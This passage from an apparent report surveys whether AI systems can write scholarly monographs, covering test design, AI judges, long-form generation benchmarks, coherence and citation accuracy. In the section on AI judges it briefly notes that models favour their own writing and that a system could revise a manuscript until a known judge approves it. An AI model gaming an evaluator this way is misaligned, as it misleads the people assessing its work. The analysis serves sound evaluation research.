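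Testers should register each test publicly before it begins and report the result whatever it is, so that failed attempts are counted too. If twenty companies each tested an inadequate system with a 5 per cent risk of a false pass, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed, and that company would certainly publicize its result. The system can still discard its own drafts, as in one GDPval experiment where GPT-5 made four attempts at each task and a GPT-5 judge picked the best without human involvement.

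Specialists with no ties to the developer should choose the topics and keep them secret until the test starts. The best topics are those with important evidence that appeared after the model's training data ends, such as a newly opened archive or a new census. Otherwise the system might repeat an argument from an obscure dissertation in its training data, and judges who hadn't read it would credit the system with an original idea. An agent with web access can still find later work, so the log should list every document it opened, to let someone compare its thesis with those in the documents. Recent topics have less literature to master, so the matched human book should be on an equally recent topic.

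A separate team should check the sources, since specialists reading for argument seldom look up the notes. The team would draw notes at random from both books and find each cited work. If it checks 100 notes and finds no fabricated citation, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of the notes are fabricated. A book with 800 notes could still contain up to about two dozen fabrications. Checking all 800 at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, so it makes sense to begin with a sample and check the rest if the sample contains a fabrication. Checking for misattributed claims takes longer, because the checker has to read the source and not just find it.

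### Could language models do the reading?

An AI judge would remove most of the cost of the test. The evidence that one could replace specialist judges is weak so far, and most of it is about judging books without reading them.

Thelwall and Cox gave ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the titles and descriptions (mostly publishers' blurbs) of 9,830 books in the social sciences, arts and humanities. They asked it five times to grade each book on the REF's scale of one to four stars, then averaged the results. For the 4,112 books classed only as social science, the correlation between the average grades and the logarithm of citations was 0.377. The grades therefore account for about 14 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of citations, and citations are a poor guide to quality.

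Most books got three stars, so the grades hardly separate competent books from strong ones. Social-science books whose blurbs mentioned theory, interviews or ethnography tended to score higher, and a system that wrote its own blurb could exploit this by mentioning them. Thelwall and Cox call the scores guesses. They think the scores may help librarians compare whole collections but are too weak for judging individual books.

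Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-assisted evaluation of scholarly monographs*, had GPT-4o rate the abstracts of 2,248 sociology monographs on 40 qualities, such as concision and coherence. The ratings correlated more strongly with citations and online attention than with a standard readability index, so they probably reflected more than how easy the abstracts were to read. Li and colleagues conclude that language models can assist in evaluating monographs but can't yet do it on their own.

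Current models are much more capable, and GPT-6 Astra's context window could easily hold both books of a pair, so it could compare the full texts. That doesn't show that its choices would match those of specialists. The most encouraging result is from GDPval, where an automated grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. But the tasks were short, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

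AI judges have two further weaknesses. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it, which would seriously bias a contest between a model and a professor. And if the judge's identity is known, a system can revise its manuscript until that judge would approve it, whether or not the book improves. Testers could reduce both problems by using several judges from different companies and keeping their identities secret. They could then have specialists read a random sample of the same pairs and measure how often the specialists and the AI judges agree. If agreement were high on full manuscripts, and on the pairs with a known answer, AI judges could take over some of the 1,860 hours. For now, they are most useful for screening out manuscripts that don't merit twelve hours of a reader's time.

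## How do AI systems write text as long as a book, and what goes wrong as it grows?

The simplest way to get a book from a language model is to ask for the whole book in a single response. A monograph would just fit in one response from GPT-6 Astra. Some models from 2025 had lower limits on the length of a response. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits of ten of them. GPT-4.1 could write 32,800 tokens at a time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write 64,000, although each could read about a million. But most models ended their answers long before they reached the limit.

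### Why one long answer fails

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, measured how far short of the requested length models stop. Their benchmark, VOLTBench, tests models on documents of 5 to 500 sections, the longest about 100,000 words. The tasks include stories, diaries, company profiles and libraries of computer code. Each model gets every request five times, so the results also show how much the length varies between identical requests. The table gives results for a task with 100 sections, for which the accuracy scores imply a target of 20,000 words.

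| Model | Average words | Average sections | Standard deviation of length, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10.3 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7 | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 4.3 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 20.7 | 2.2% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45 | 45.4% |

Models failed about half of the tasks with up to 50 sections and every task with more than 50. Some stopped early, occasionally adding that they hoped the sections were helpful. Others wrote the first few sections and then jumped to the last. Consistent length can also be a sign of failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts were almost equally long because it stopped after two sections every time.

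All the models in the table are now outdated, so these lengths are weak evidence of what a system can do in 2026. The causes matter more, because they explain why developers build book-writing systems the way they do.

Models have trouble writing long text partly because of how they are trained. Developers teach a model to follow instructions by showing it examples of good answers. Few of those examples run to thousands of words, so the model learns that answers normally end after a page or two. Long answers can also drift, because the model continues mostly from its own text. If an early section wanders off the topic, later sections continue from there. A phrase that has appeared three times also becomes more likely to appear a fourth.

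He and colleagues looked for signs of this inside two small models. They tracked attention, which is roughly the weight a model gives each earlier token when choosing the next one, and focused on the weight given to the instructions. In a diary task with 40 sections, that weight rose briefly at the start of each new section. In one model, it fell to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens, and the model began to repeat itself. In the other, it spiked unusually high just before the model skipped to the final section. The researchers treat this as a correlation, since other causes could produce the same failures.

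They also tried a simple remedy. When a section reaches its planned length, their method raises the probability of the next section's title, and it blocks the token that ends the answer until the last section has begun. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 15,651 words on average, up from 445, and an AI judge gave its stories the same score as before, 86.7 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the gain as 148 per cent over "the base model", but the figures show that this is the gain over LongWriter-8B. Over Qwen2.5-7B itself the increase is about 35-fold.) Part of the problem, then, was only that the model stopped too early, but forcing it to continue doesn't give it a plan for what to write.

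### Writing in parts

AI systems usually write long texts by planning first and then writing one part at a time. In 2018, well before ChatGPT, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin had a model write a short premise and then a story based on it. Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023), both by Yang and colleagues, drafted stories of a few thousand words from an outline. DOC used a more detailed outline so that the draft would stay closer to it.

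In 2024 researchers at Stanford applied the idea to non-fiction with STORM, a system that writes Wikipedia-style articles. It finds several perspectives on a topic, simulates interviews in which a writer with each perspective questions an expert who answers from web sources, and turns the results into an outline before writing the sections. LongWriter, from the same year, used a plan-and-write procedure to produce long examples and then trained models on them, so that the models could write more than 10,000 words in one response. This was still unreliable. The table shows that LongWriter-8B wrote the most, but its length also varied the most, and much of its text was repetition.

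A current system expands a request into an outline of the whole book, then into plans for chapters and sections. These plans can be long. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) created plans for about 6,000 existing books by summarising them at several levels of detail. The plans made up 39 per cent of the resulting tokens and the books 60 per cent. At that ratio, a 120,000-token monograph would need about 78,000 tokens of plans.

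The system then drafts one section at a time. *RH-RAG* (2026) gives a compact formula for this step:

*S*ᵢ = Writer(*O*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ₋₁, *G*ᵢ₋₁)

To write each section, the main model receives the plan for that section, relevant passages from the sources, a one- or two-sentence summary of the previous section, and a running summary of the whole document so far. A smaller model updates both summaries after each section. The amount of text the main model has to read therefore stays about the same, however long the document becomes.

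The running summary loses detail as the book grows. If the summary is 1,000 words long, each word stands for sixty words of text by the time the draft reaches 60,000 words. The summary is likely to drop qualifications first. A finding that dockers' unions opposed rent control in two northern ports before 1955 becomes "unions opposed rent control", and a later chapter may build on the shorter version.

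A long context window reduces this problem. A finished 90,000-word draft takes up about 13 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's input limit, so the system can reread all of it. If it wrote the book in 45 equal segments and reread the draft so far before writing each one, it would read about 2.6 million tokens in total, or 22 times the length of the book. That is feasible, although models become less accurate as the window fills, and notes and sources also take up space in it.

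Agents with files can also look up what they need. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), an agent called NSTAgent writes a novel chapter by chapter. It receives the full outline and a structured record of the state of the story, and it has tools to reread a chapter, search for an earlier fact, write the current chapter, and correct errors in the current or any previous chapter. It cannot change the outline once writing begins.

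Few scholars would want to keep to a fixed outline. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) describes a non-fiction system that works more like a scholar in this respect. It writes one to three chapters at a time, usually four to eight in all. As it goes, it checks whether new evidence is relevant and good enough, looks for contradictions with finished chapters, and revises the outline if a section is missing, redundant or in the wrong place.

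### Length is mostly solved

A system that writes in parts can produce a text as long as a monograph. Shetty and colleagues used ten models from 2025 to generate GhostWriteBench, a collection of 325 books for testing software that identifies which model wrote a text. For each book, the model wrote an outline, then wrote the text one segment at a time, using the outline, the previous segment and a running summary. It also saw extracts from human books as examples. The procedure included no research or revision.

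GPT-5.1 wrote outlines of about 4,100 words and segments of about 4,400. It took 16 steps on average to produce a book of 69,300 words, which cost $3.41. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 88,100 words, about the same as the 88,000 in a sample of 100 human books. Other models wrote much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 20,500 words, and the average for the whole collection was 49,000. All 325 books together cost about $530. Newer models have since replaced most of the ten models used, so the same procedure would probably produce books at least this long today.

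In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) asked four OpenAI models for a text of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts, and collected 100 stories and 30 essays from each model.

| Model | Average story, in characters | Average essay, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,045 | 36,489 |
| GPT-4o mini | 110,889 | 28,196 |
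| GPT-5 mini | 347,045 | 157,692 |
| GPT-5 | 601,187 | 313,301 |

At six characters a word, counting spaces, GPT-3.5's essays had about 6,100 words and GPT-5's had about 52,000. GPT-5's stories had about 100,000. The requested length was equivalent to about 150,000 words, so GPT-5 wrote about two thirds of it in stories and a third in essays. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini are long out of date, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times.

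The gap between stories and essays may matter for scholarly books. A novelist can always add another episode, but an essayist who has made the argument can add only more evidence or objections. Tanaka-Ishii's models had no sources to draw on, so a 52,000-word essay was perhaps already longer than its contents justified.

### Do the parts hold together?

Coherence is harder to measure than length, and the results are worse. Shetty and colleagues asked ten volunteers at their university to rate five passages from one book by each model and give an overall verdict on each book. Coherence averaged 4.3 out of 5 for the passages and 3.8 for the books as wholes. The raters barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The only book purely in social science and philosophy, written by a DeepSeek model, had the lowest passage scores of the ten for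 relevance, engagement, coherence and fluency. That result isn't encouraging, but one book by an older model is weak evidence.

The most ambitious attempt to train a model for whole books comes from Zierstek and colleagues at the company Pageshift Entertainment. They used public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, most of them old. A language model summarised each book scene by scene, then chapter by chapter, then as a whole. The researchers then trained their own model to work in the reverse order, starting from a short request and writing a plan for the book, then plans for the chapters, and finally the human author's original text. The model has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which is small by current standards.

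To test it, they wrote 360 requests for novels, two thirds for original stories and one third for fan fiction. They scored the writing on seven properties that narrative theorists consider important, such as whether a character responds when something blocks a goal. The new model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven but lost to Claude Opus 4.8 on three. It passed the test of whether a mystery stays open 32.2 per cent of the time, while both of the larger models passed less than 8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are from 2026, so this comparison is much more current than most, although both models have successors.

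However, these quality scores are for first chapters only, and a good first chapter is poor evidence of a good book. The researchers rated how closely each chapter followed its own plan, on a scale from 1 to 7 that they converted to percentages. Scores fell from 73.1 per cent for chapter 1 to 65.4 for chapter 2 and 50.8 for the last chapter they evaluated, or from about 5.4 to 4.0 on the original scale. Very long outputs eventually got stuck in repetition and never recovered.

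Some planned content also never reached the text. For original fiction, the short preview of the book scored 93.7 per cent for following the request. The book plan scored 54.2 per cent for following the preview, and the first chapter scored only 39.2 per cent for following the book plan. Some of that last drop may be unavoidable, since much of a book plan concerns later chapters. But the chapter scored 73.1 per cent for following its own plan, so a chapter can do most of what its immediate instructions require and still serve the book badly.

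During drafting, about half of the model's attention went to its plans and other earlier material, and the rest to the chapter in progress, so it wasn't ignoring the plans. Short training examples can't fully explain the decline either, since the researchers trained the model on texts of up to 262,144 tokens. A larger model might follow its plans more closely, but the study doesn't test that, so the decline could be a weakness of small models or of the method itself.

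*ConWriter* (2026) finds that even strong models still let stories drift into inconsistency, but that the number of errors per unit of length does not consistently rise as stories get longer. Some models had a lower error rate in stories four times as long. One might expect the rate to rise, because a document with 100 factual claims has 4,950 pairs of claims that could conflict, and one with 1,000 claims has 499,500. The paper gives several possible reasons for the result, including that a long, coherent stretch lowers the rate when a story has only a few errors. Even a constant rate would be a problem for a scholarly book, because a text ten times as long would have ten times as many contradictions, and readers of a monograph are less forgiving of them than readers of a thriller.

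*Lost in Stories* (2026) classifies such contradictions in stories. In one example, a character says in chapter 5 that he has never seen a woman he spent time with in chapter 2. Mistakes about facts and the order of events are the most common, and they tend to cluster around the middle of a story. The same pattern is plausible in a scholarly book, because the introduction and conclusion are clear in the model's plan and most of the detail accumulates in the middle chapters.

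### Repetition, sameness and lists

Crude repetition has become much rarer, though subtler differences from human writing remain. Shetty and colleagues found that their AI-written books were similar to human ones on several measures of repeated phrases and varied vocabulary. Their raters gave the language of the passages 4.3 out of 5 for fluency and 4.4 for diversity.

Tanaka-Ishii counts how often a text reuses strings of characters of different lengths. The word "banana" contains five strings of two letters (ba, an, na, an, na), of which three are distinct. In a long text, let *S*ₘ be the effective number of different strings of length *m*. She fits its growth in two ways:

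log₂ *S*ₘ ∝ *m*^β  or  log₂ *S*ₘ ∝ (log₂ *m*)^γ

A higher exponent means that longer strings keep introducing new patterns, and a lower one means the text reuses more of what it already contains. On Tanaka-Ishii's main measure, β averaged 0.49 for GPT-5's stories and 0.37 for human texts of similar length, and γ averaged 1.04 for GPT-5's stories and 0.88 for the human texts. GPT-3.5's texts, by contrast, had lower exponents than human texts and more long, uninformative repetitions. In her interpretation, human authors keep returning to things they have already established, while GPT models rely more on structure they generate locally.

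If she is right, this matters for a monograph's argument, which constantly returns to its own terms and findings. But her method counts characters and doesn't measure meaning. She also compared the GPT essays only with other GPT texts, because she could not find enough human essays of that length. Her results are therefore only a reason to look for weak links between chapters in AI-written scholarship.

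In her figures, the GPT texts were also more alike than the human texts. The standard deviation of β for GPT-5's stories was half that for the human texts, and the standard deviation of γ was a third. The design exaggerates this similarity, because every story came from the same prompt, which did not give a subject, while the human texts had many different authors. A fairer comparison would give the model a hundred different topics.

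Shetty and colleagues varied the genre and still found that each model had a strong style. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure how hard each word was to predict and how that difficulty changed from one word to the next. Books by the same model produced similar patterns even when their subjects differed. The best versions of the method separated AI-written books from books by ten human authors without error. All ten authors came from Project Gutenberg and mostly wrote in an older style, so modern academic prose might be harder to tell apart from AI writing. A specialist reading for argument might not notice these patterns, but a press could check for them with such software in minutes.

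Uniform structure probably has a simpler cause, the procedure itself. NSTAgent has to keep each chapter within 20 per cent of a target length. The non-fiction system aims for five to seven chapters for most requests, whatever the subject. Rules like these prevent worse faults, such as a 300-word chapter, but a reader who saw several such books would soon recognise the pattern.

Something similar may explain why AI-written non-fiction so often has lists where it should have reasoning. A plan is usually a list, and the plans that Zierstek and colleagues built consist of bullet points, typically of 10 to 20 words each. When a model has to turn six points into a section, the safest response is to give each a paragraph, and the list doesn't show how the third point depends on the second. A writer has to explain why one point in an argument follows from another, whereas in a story the order of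 events supplies much of the connection. None of these studies measures this fault directly. A planner could reduce it by also recording the links between points.

### From stories to arguments

Most of this evidence concerns fiction, because novels are the easiest long texts to collect and nobody needs to check their sources. Some of it applies directly to scholarly books. A system that gives a character inconsistent ages can also give inconsistent dates for a strike, and one that departs from its plan by chapter 10 will do so whatever the subject.

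Other results about stories can be adapted to scholarly books. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) points out that a system's memory has to represent the world of the story and not just its text. In one example, someone has moved a book, and a conventional memory supplies the new location, so a character who has no way of knowing it walks straight there. Historians make the same mistake when they write about officials in 1947 as if those officials had read archives that opened in 1990. The paper also notes that a development such as a betrayal may build up over many chapters, and the memory has to recognise it as one thing without losing the individual facts. The memory has to handle a cumulative argument in the same way.

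Some weaknesses of AI-written fiction would do less harm in a monograph. Zierstek and colleagues complain that general-purpose models explain too much and resolve conflicts too directly, because developers train them to be helpful. Scholars are supposed to explain, but a model writing scholarship may still resolve conflicts too quickly, by raising a serious objection and dismissing it in the next sentence.

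Tests on fiction also miss changes in what a word means, which can ruin an argument. Suppose chapter 2 of a book on unions and housing counts tenants' associations as unions, but chapter 7 leaves them out when it compares two countries. Every sentence might be true and none might contradict another, yet the comparison would be wrong. To catch this, a checker has to notice the change and work out which conclusions depended on the old meaning. A system could do well on every benchmark described here and still make this mistake throughout a book.

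A coherent book can still be pointless, and none of these studies used specialists to judge whether a long AI-written text makes a worthwhile argument. VOLTBench uses an AI judge to score its stories, the volunteers who read for GhostWriteBench were not experts in the subjects, and Zierstek and colleagues used a language model to extract information from each chapter and fixed rules to score it.

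### Does revision remove the faults?

Revision should help, since a contradiction is easier to find in a finished text than to avoid while drafting. In *Lost in Stories*, a language model checks for contradictions, quotes both conflicting sentences and gives their locations. A person or another agent can verify the result in a minute. The same procedure could work for dates, names, figures and definitions in a monograph.

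The results for fiction are favourable. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* reports that its structured memory improved consistency and achieved the highest overall writing quality on three benchmarks. *ConWriter* argues for adding memory, validation and repair to an existing strong model to avoid the cost of training a new one. These methods mostly deal with faults in a specific place in the text, such as a wrong name or an event out of order, which an agent can fix by changing a sentence.

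Fixing a flawed argument often means changing several parts of a book. If an objection defeats a claim in chapter 3, the author may have to narrow the claim there, drop a comparison from chapter 5, and rewrite the conclusion. An AI agent that can search its files can find the passages that mention the claim, but passages that rely on it without mentioning it are harder to find. If the agent corrects only the passages that mention it, the book may end up less consistent than before.

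Citations make large revisions riskier too. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* uses a program to assemble the final report from the finished chapters. It warns the model not to rewrite the report itself, because doing so silently drops citation markers and leaves the references mismatched with the text. The model may still reread the report and review its logic, but this precaution discourages the thorough final rewrite that most scholarly books get. Better software could keep each citation attached to its claim through any number of drafts.

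It is an open question whether agents can carry out such a rewrite, but testing it would take fairly little work. Researchers could take a sound manuscript, tell an agent that one finding in an early chapter is false, and count how many of the dependent later passages the agent finds and fixes.

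## Can AI systems use the literature accurately enough?

A scholarly book has to be accurate about its sources as well as internally consistent. AI systems have become much less likely to invent sources, but they still overlook important works and often misreport the ones they find.

### How a source gets into the text

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple deep-research system that works in the usual way. A language model turns the question into search queries, summarises the results, and uses the summary to write better queries. After several rounds, the system discards documents that look irrelevant, ranks the rest and keeps the best. It then writes a report from those documents, with citations for its claims.

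An AI system can make errors at every step of using the literature. If it searches for "tenants' unions", it may miss a study of "rent strikes". If it selects documents by title and abstract, it may drop a book whose blurb doesn't mention the one relevant chapter. If the full text is behind a paywall, it may cite the work from its abstract alone, and abstracts tend to leave out the conditions under which a finding holds. While writing, it may attribute a claim to the wrong source, or add a reference based on its training without looking it up.

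Early search results can also bias the rest of the work. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a system that scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree, but states that the system cannot fully prevent this bias or keep citations from gradually ceasing to match their sources.

### Finding the works that matter

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven deep-research products on the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. Each survey classified an average of 53 papers, and the best product, which used OpenAI's o3, found 20.9 per cent of them, or about 11. In a re-test with three current agents, the top score was 25.1 per cent, and the gains came mainly from listing more papers.

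Patel and colleagues had AI systems write the related-work sections of 63 computer-science papers from the papers' abstracts. OpenAI's deep-research product did best, but it cited only 18.7 per cent of the essential references in the human-written sections. The main conclusions held for a later set of 200 papers that included some economics.

These scores probably make the systems look worse than they are. Two experts on the same topic would not choose identical references either, so a fair comparison would measure how much their choices overlap. Still, a reviewer for a university press who found four fifths of the expected works missing would not recommend the book.

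Coverage of facts is better than coverage of references. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built trees of linked topics from Wikipedia, used them to create 144 research questions, and checked each agent's report for about 300 relationships from the relevant tree. Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8. The agents saw only the question, so a sensible report could lose points for leaving out something the question didn't clearly ask for. An earlier Claude model wrote the questions, which may have helped Claude Opus 5. But specialists expect a monograph to go well beyond Wikipedia, so the test is lenient in that respect.

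Agents also have difficulty knowing when to stop searching. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) asks agents for complete lists of items. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent scored 81.9 per cent on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy, but only 66.1 per cent of its answers were fully correct. Agents sometimes missed obscure items, and sometimes found every item but kept searching and added wrong ones.

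A book-writing agent could search for far longer than these products do. It could use each relevant book's notes to find older works and look up later works that cite the book, as scholars do. That ought to raise coverage considerably.

### Answers that experts preferred

The most favourable comparison with human experts comes from *OpenScholar* (2024), which describes a system that answers questions from a large collection of scientific papers. Experts compared its answers with 108 that other experts had written. They preferred the system's answer 70 per cent of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51 per cent when it used a much smaller model.

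Length explains some of OpenScholar's advantage. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the human answers averaged 424 words, while the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447. The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth, which are easier to achieve in a longer answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would presumably do better. But even 1,447 words is under 2 per cent of a monograph, and the experts had supplied the questions. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers say such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

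### References to works that do not exist

Models that write references from memory often invent them. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent, often by combining a real scholar's name with a fictitious title. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an economics study in which over 30 per cent of GPT-3.5's references did not exist. Reliability fell as the prompts became more specialised, which is a problem for monographs because their topics are usually specialised.

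Not all later models have improved. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for references and found that between 14 and 95 per cent were invalid. Turning on web search had no consistent effect.

Rates are lower for systems that routinely search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited when answering questions from DeepResearch Bench, a common test of these systems. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Google's 2025 deep-research agent had the highest rate, 13.3 per cent, and OpenAI's agent from the same year had a rate of 3.5 per cent.

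Search does not prevent fabrication if the model can still write a reference from memory. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may do better because it cites only pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this. Engineers can enforce such a rule by storing every document under a number, letting the model cite only the numbers, and having an ordinary program print the bibliography. Another program can compare each quotation with the stored text, which would have caught the invented quotations in several recent books. A well-built system should therefore produce almost no fabricated citations.

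Many human authors who use AI evidently take no such precautions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references also fail to match, so they took the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase. They estimate that, by August 2025, 1.91 per cent of references in new papers on SSRN, a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities, did not exist. The rates for three scientific repositories were 0.39 per cent or less.

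Review before publication catches few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85 per cent of the non-existent references remained. An audit in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, and in one of every 277 from early 2026. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers, and that publishers had not responded in 98.4 per cent of cases.

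### Real works that do not support the claim

Misattributed claims are more common and harder to prevent. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write reports with citations, fetching each cited page, and using a language model to compare the page with the claim. For the strongest models, over 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result.

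This is a strict test, and its results may be too pessimistic. The software applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, though the citation may belong to only some of them. A claim also fails if the judge's verdict is uncertain. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested.

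More worryingly, longer searches made the models' citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, which is still far fewer than a monograph needs. The share of GPT-5.4's claims that the cited page supported fell from 79 to 17 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine.

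However, accuracy depends heavily on the system's design. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with ordinary search tools cited a supporting source 50 per cent of the time. In their own system, which filters and ranks documents before the model writes, the same model reached 79 per cent. The best combination of models reached 94 per cent. Human authors scored about 90 per cent, though that estimate comes from a small sample. The measure is generous, because a citation passes if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. An agent that took notes on one source at a time and saved the exact passage with each note might avoid most of the decline that Onweller and colleagues found.

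### A book with 800 cited claims

Suppose a book has 800 cited claims and each is independently wrong with probability *p*. The expected number of errors is 800*p*, and the chance of none is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the book would have 8 errors on average, and the chance of none is about 0.03 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it would have 0.8 errors on average, and the chance of none is about 45 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of no errors, the error rate could be no higher than about 1 in 15,600 claims.

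Human scholars often cite sources inaccurately. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. Of these citations, 16.9 per cent contained errors. Major errors, which usually mean that the source did not support the claim at all, occurred in 8.0 per cent of all citations. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s.

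*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge 2015), an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, gave higher estimates of 25.4 per cent for all errors and 11.9 per cent for major ones. Most of the difference comes from a change in counting. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, and the new analysis allows for this in studies that reported only the number of references. With the new method, the estimate for all errors in the older studies is 17.0 per cent.

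The table applies these rates, and some of those for AI, to the 800 claims.

| Source of the rate | Claims in error | Errors in 800 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in Patel and colleagues | 5.6% | 45 |
| Human authors in medicine, major errors | 8.0% | 64 |
| Human authors in medicine, all errors | 16.9% | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Onweller and colleagues | 23.2% | 186 |
| GPT-5.4 in Onweller and colleagues | 52.3% | 418 |

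The rows are only roughly comparable, because each study defined an error differently. The human figures come from medicine, and nobody seems to have produced a similar estimate for the social sciences. The error rate there could be lower, since notes in a monograph often give a page number and authors may know their main sources very well. But it could also be higher, since claims about what a theorist meant are easier to get wrong than the number of patients in a trial.

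Still, most professors would fail a standard of zero misattributed claims. A reasonable standard for an AI system is no fabricated works and no more misattributed claims than in a comparable human-written book. The best systems may already meet the misattribution standard for short texts about accessible papers, but ordinary products clearly don't.

The distribution of errors matters as well as their number. A system that misreads a source may repeat the mistake each time it cites that source, so errors come in groups. If 200 sources support four claims each and the system has a 1 per cent chance of misreading each source, the expected number of errors is still 8, but the chance of none rises to 13 per cent. Four errors about the book's main opponent would do more damage than eight scattered through the background chapter.

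### Books, paywalls and print

Most of these tests use web pages and scientific papers. A social scientist also relies on books, many of them expensive, old or in a foreign language.

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a research system that reads only open-access work, and says other current systems have the same limit. *VeriTrace* does not read material behind paywalls or logins either. About 46 to 50 per cent of new scientific literature is open in some form, so such systems may miss half of the relevant literature. The open share is probably lower for scholarly books, and many older books exist only in print.

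Paywalls matter less for the claim about 2036, which assumes the system has a university library's subscriptions. Print is a bigger obstacle, but libraries scan chapters for human scholars every day, and that help doesn't count as co-authorship. However, a system that has to request each scan and wait will browse less than a professor at the shelves, so it may miss a neighbouring book that would have changed its conclusions.

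A system that can't open a book can easily cite it from what others have written about it. Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* must appear in thousands of articles, most of which reduce it to a sentence or two. A model that relies on these articles will repeat the standard summary, including any mistakes. Human authors do this too. In the medical studies, 5.3 per cent of citations were to works that had taken the claim from elsewhere.

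With full access to the literature, an AI system would have an advantage over a scholar because it could read every page, one batch at a time. A bibliography of 150 books of 90,000 words each and 300 articles of 8,000 words each contains 15.9 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 1,060 hours to read it all, nearly a third of the middle guess for writing the whole book. Scholars therefore skim, and read closely only what they expect to need.

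An AI system could also read works that the human author can't. *Automating the practice of science* argues that language models could synthesise thousands or even millions of articles, in many languages, and so reduce the dominance of Western perspectives. However, there is some evidence that models currently reinforce the dominance of prominent scholars. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references in papers on one repository tended to credit scholars who were already prominent. The real references in those papers also tended to do so, which suggests that models recommend well-known scholars.

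### Weighing schools of thought

A good review does more than list earlier works completely and accurately. In *The future of reviews* (Hauser 2025), a life scientist recalls that the hard part of writing his first review was finding patterns and gaps and connecting studies that seemed unrelated. Social scientists must also present a dispute fairly and then take a side. A review of research on factory work could accurately summarize both Burawoy's work and Harry Braverman's argument that management had stripped workers of skill and control. But the review would fail if it didn't explain that Burawoy thought Braverman had neglected the workers' own part in making the system run.

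The closest evidence on this is from *TaxoBench*, in which Zhang and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of papers that experts had classified and asked for a hierarchy of categories. On a measure of how well each paper's position matched the experts', the models scored 28 to 30 per cent, barely above the 27.5 per cent for no organisation. Two human annotators averaged 54 per cent on a subset of ten surveys. The measure penalises shallow hierarchies, and the models' had three or four levels on average, compared with nearly five for the experts'. Humans still led by 13 points after a correction for depth.

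Models did better at grouping related papers, where they agreed with the experts more than the two annotators agreed with each other. So their weakness seems to be in relating groups of works to one another, which a review of competing schools also requires. But all the surveys were about machine learning, and a classification of methods is much simpler than an argument between Marxists and their critics.

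Better search alone would not fix this. When Patel and colleagues gave their system all the essential references, its text covered only 53 per cent of the key facts in the human version, up from 31 per cent with ordinary search.

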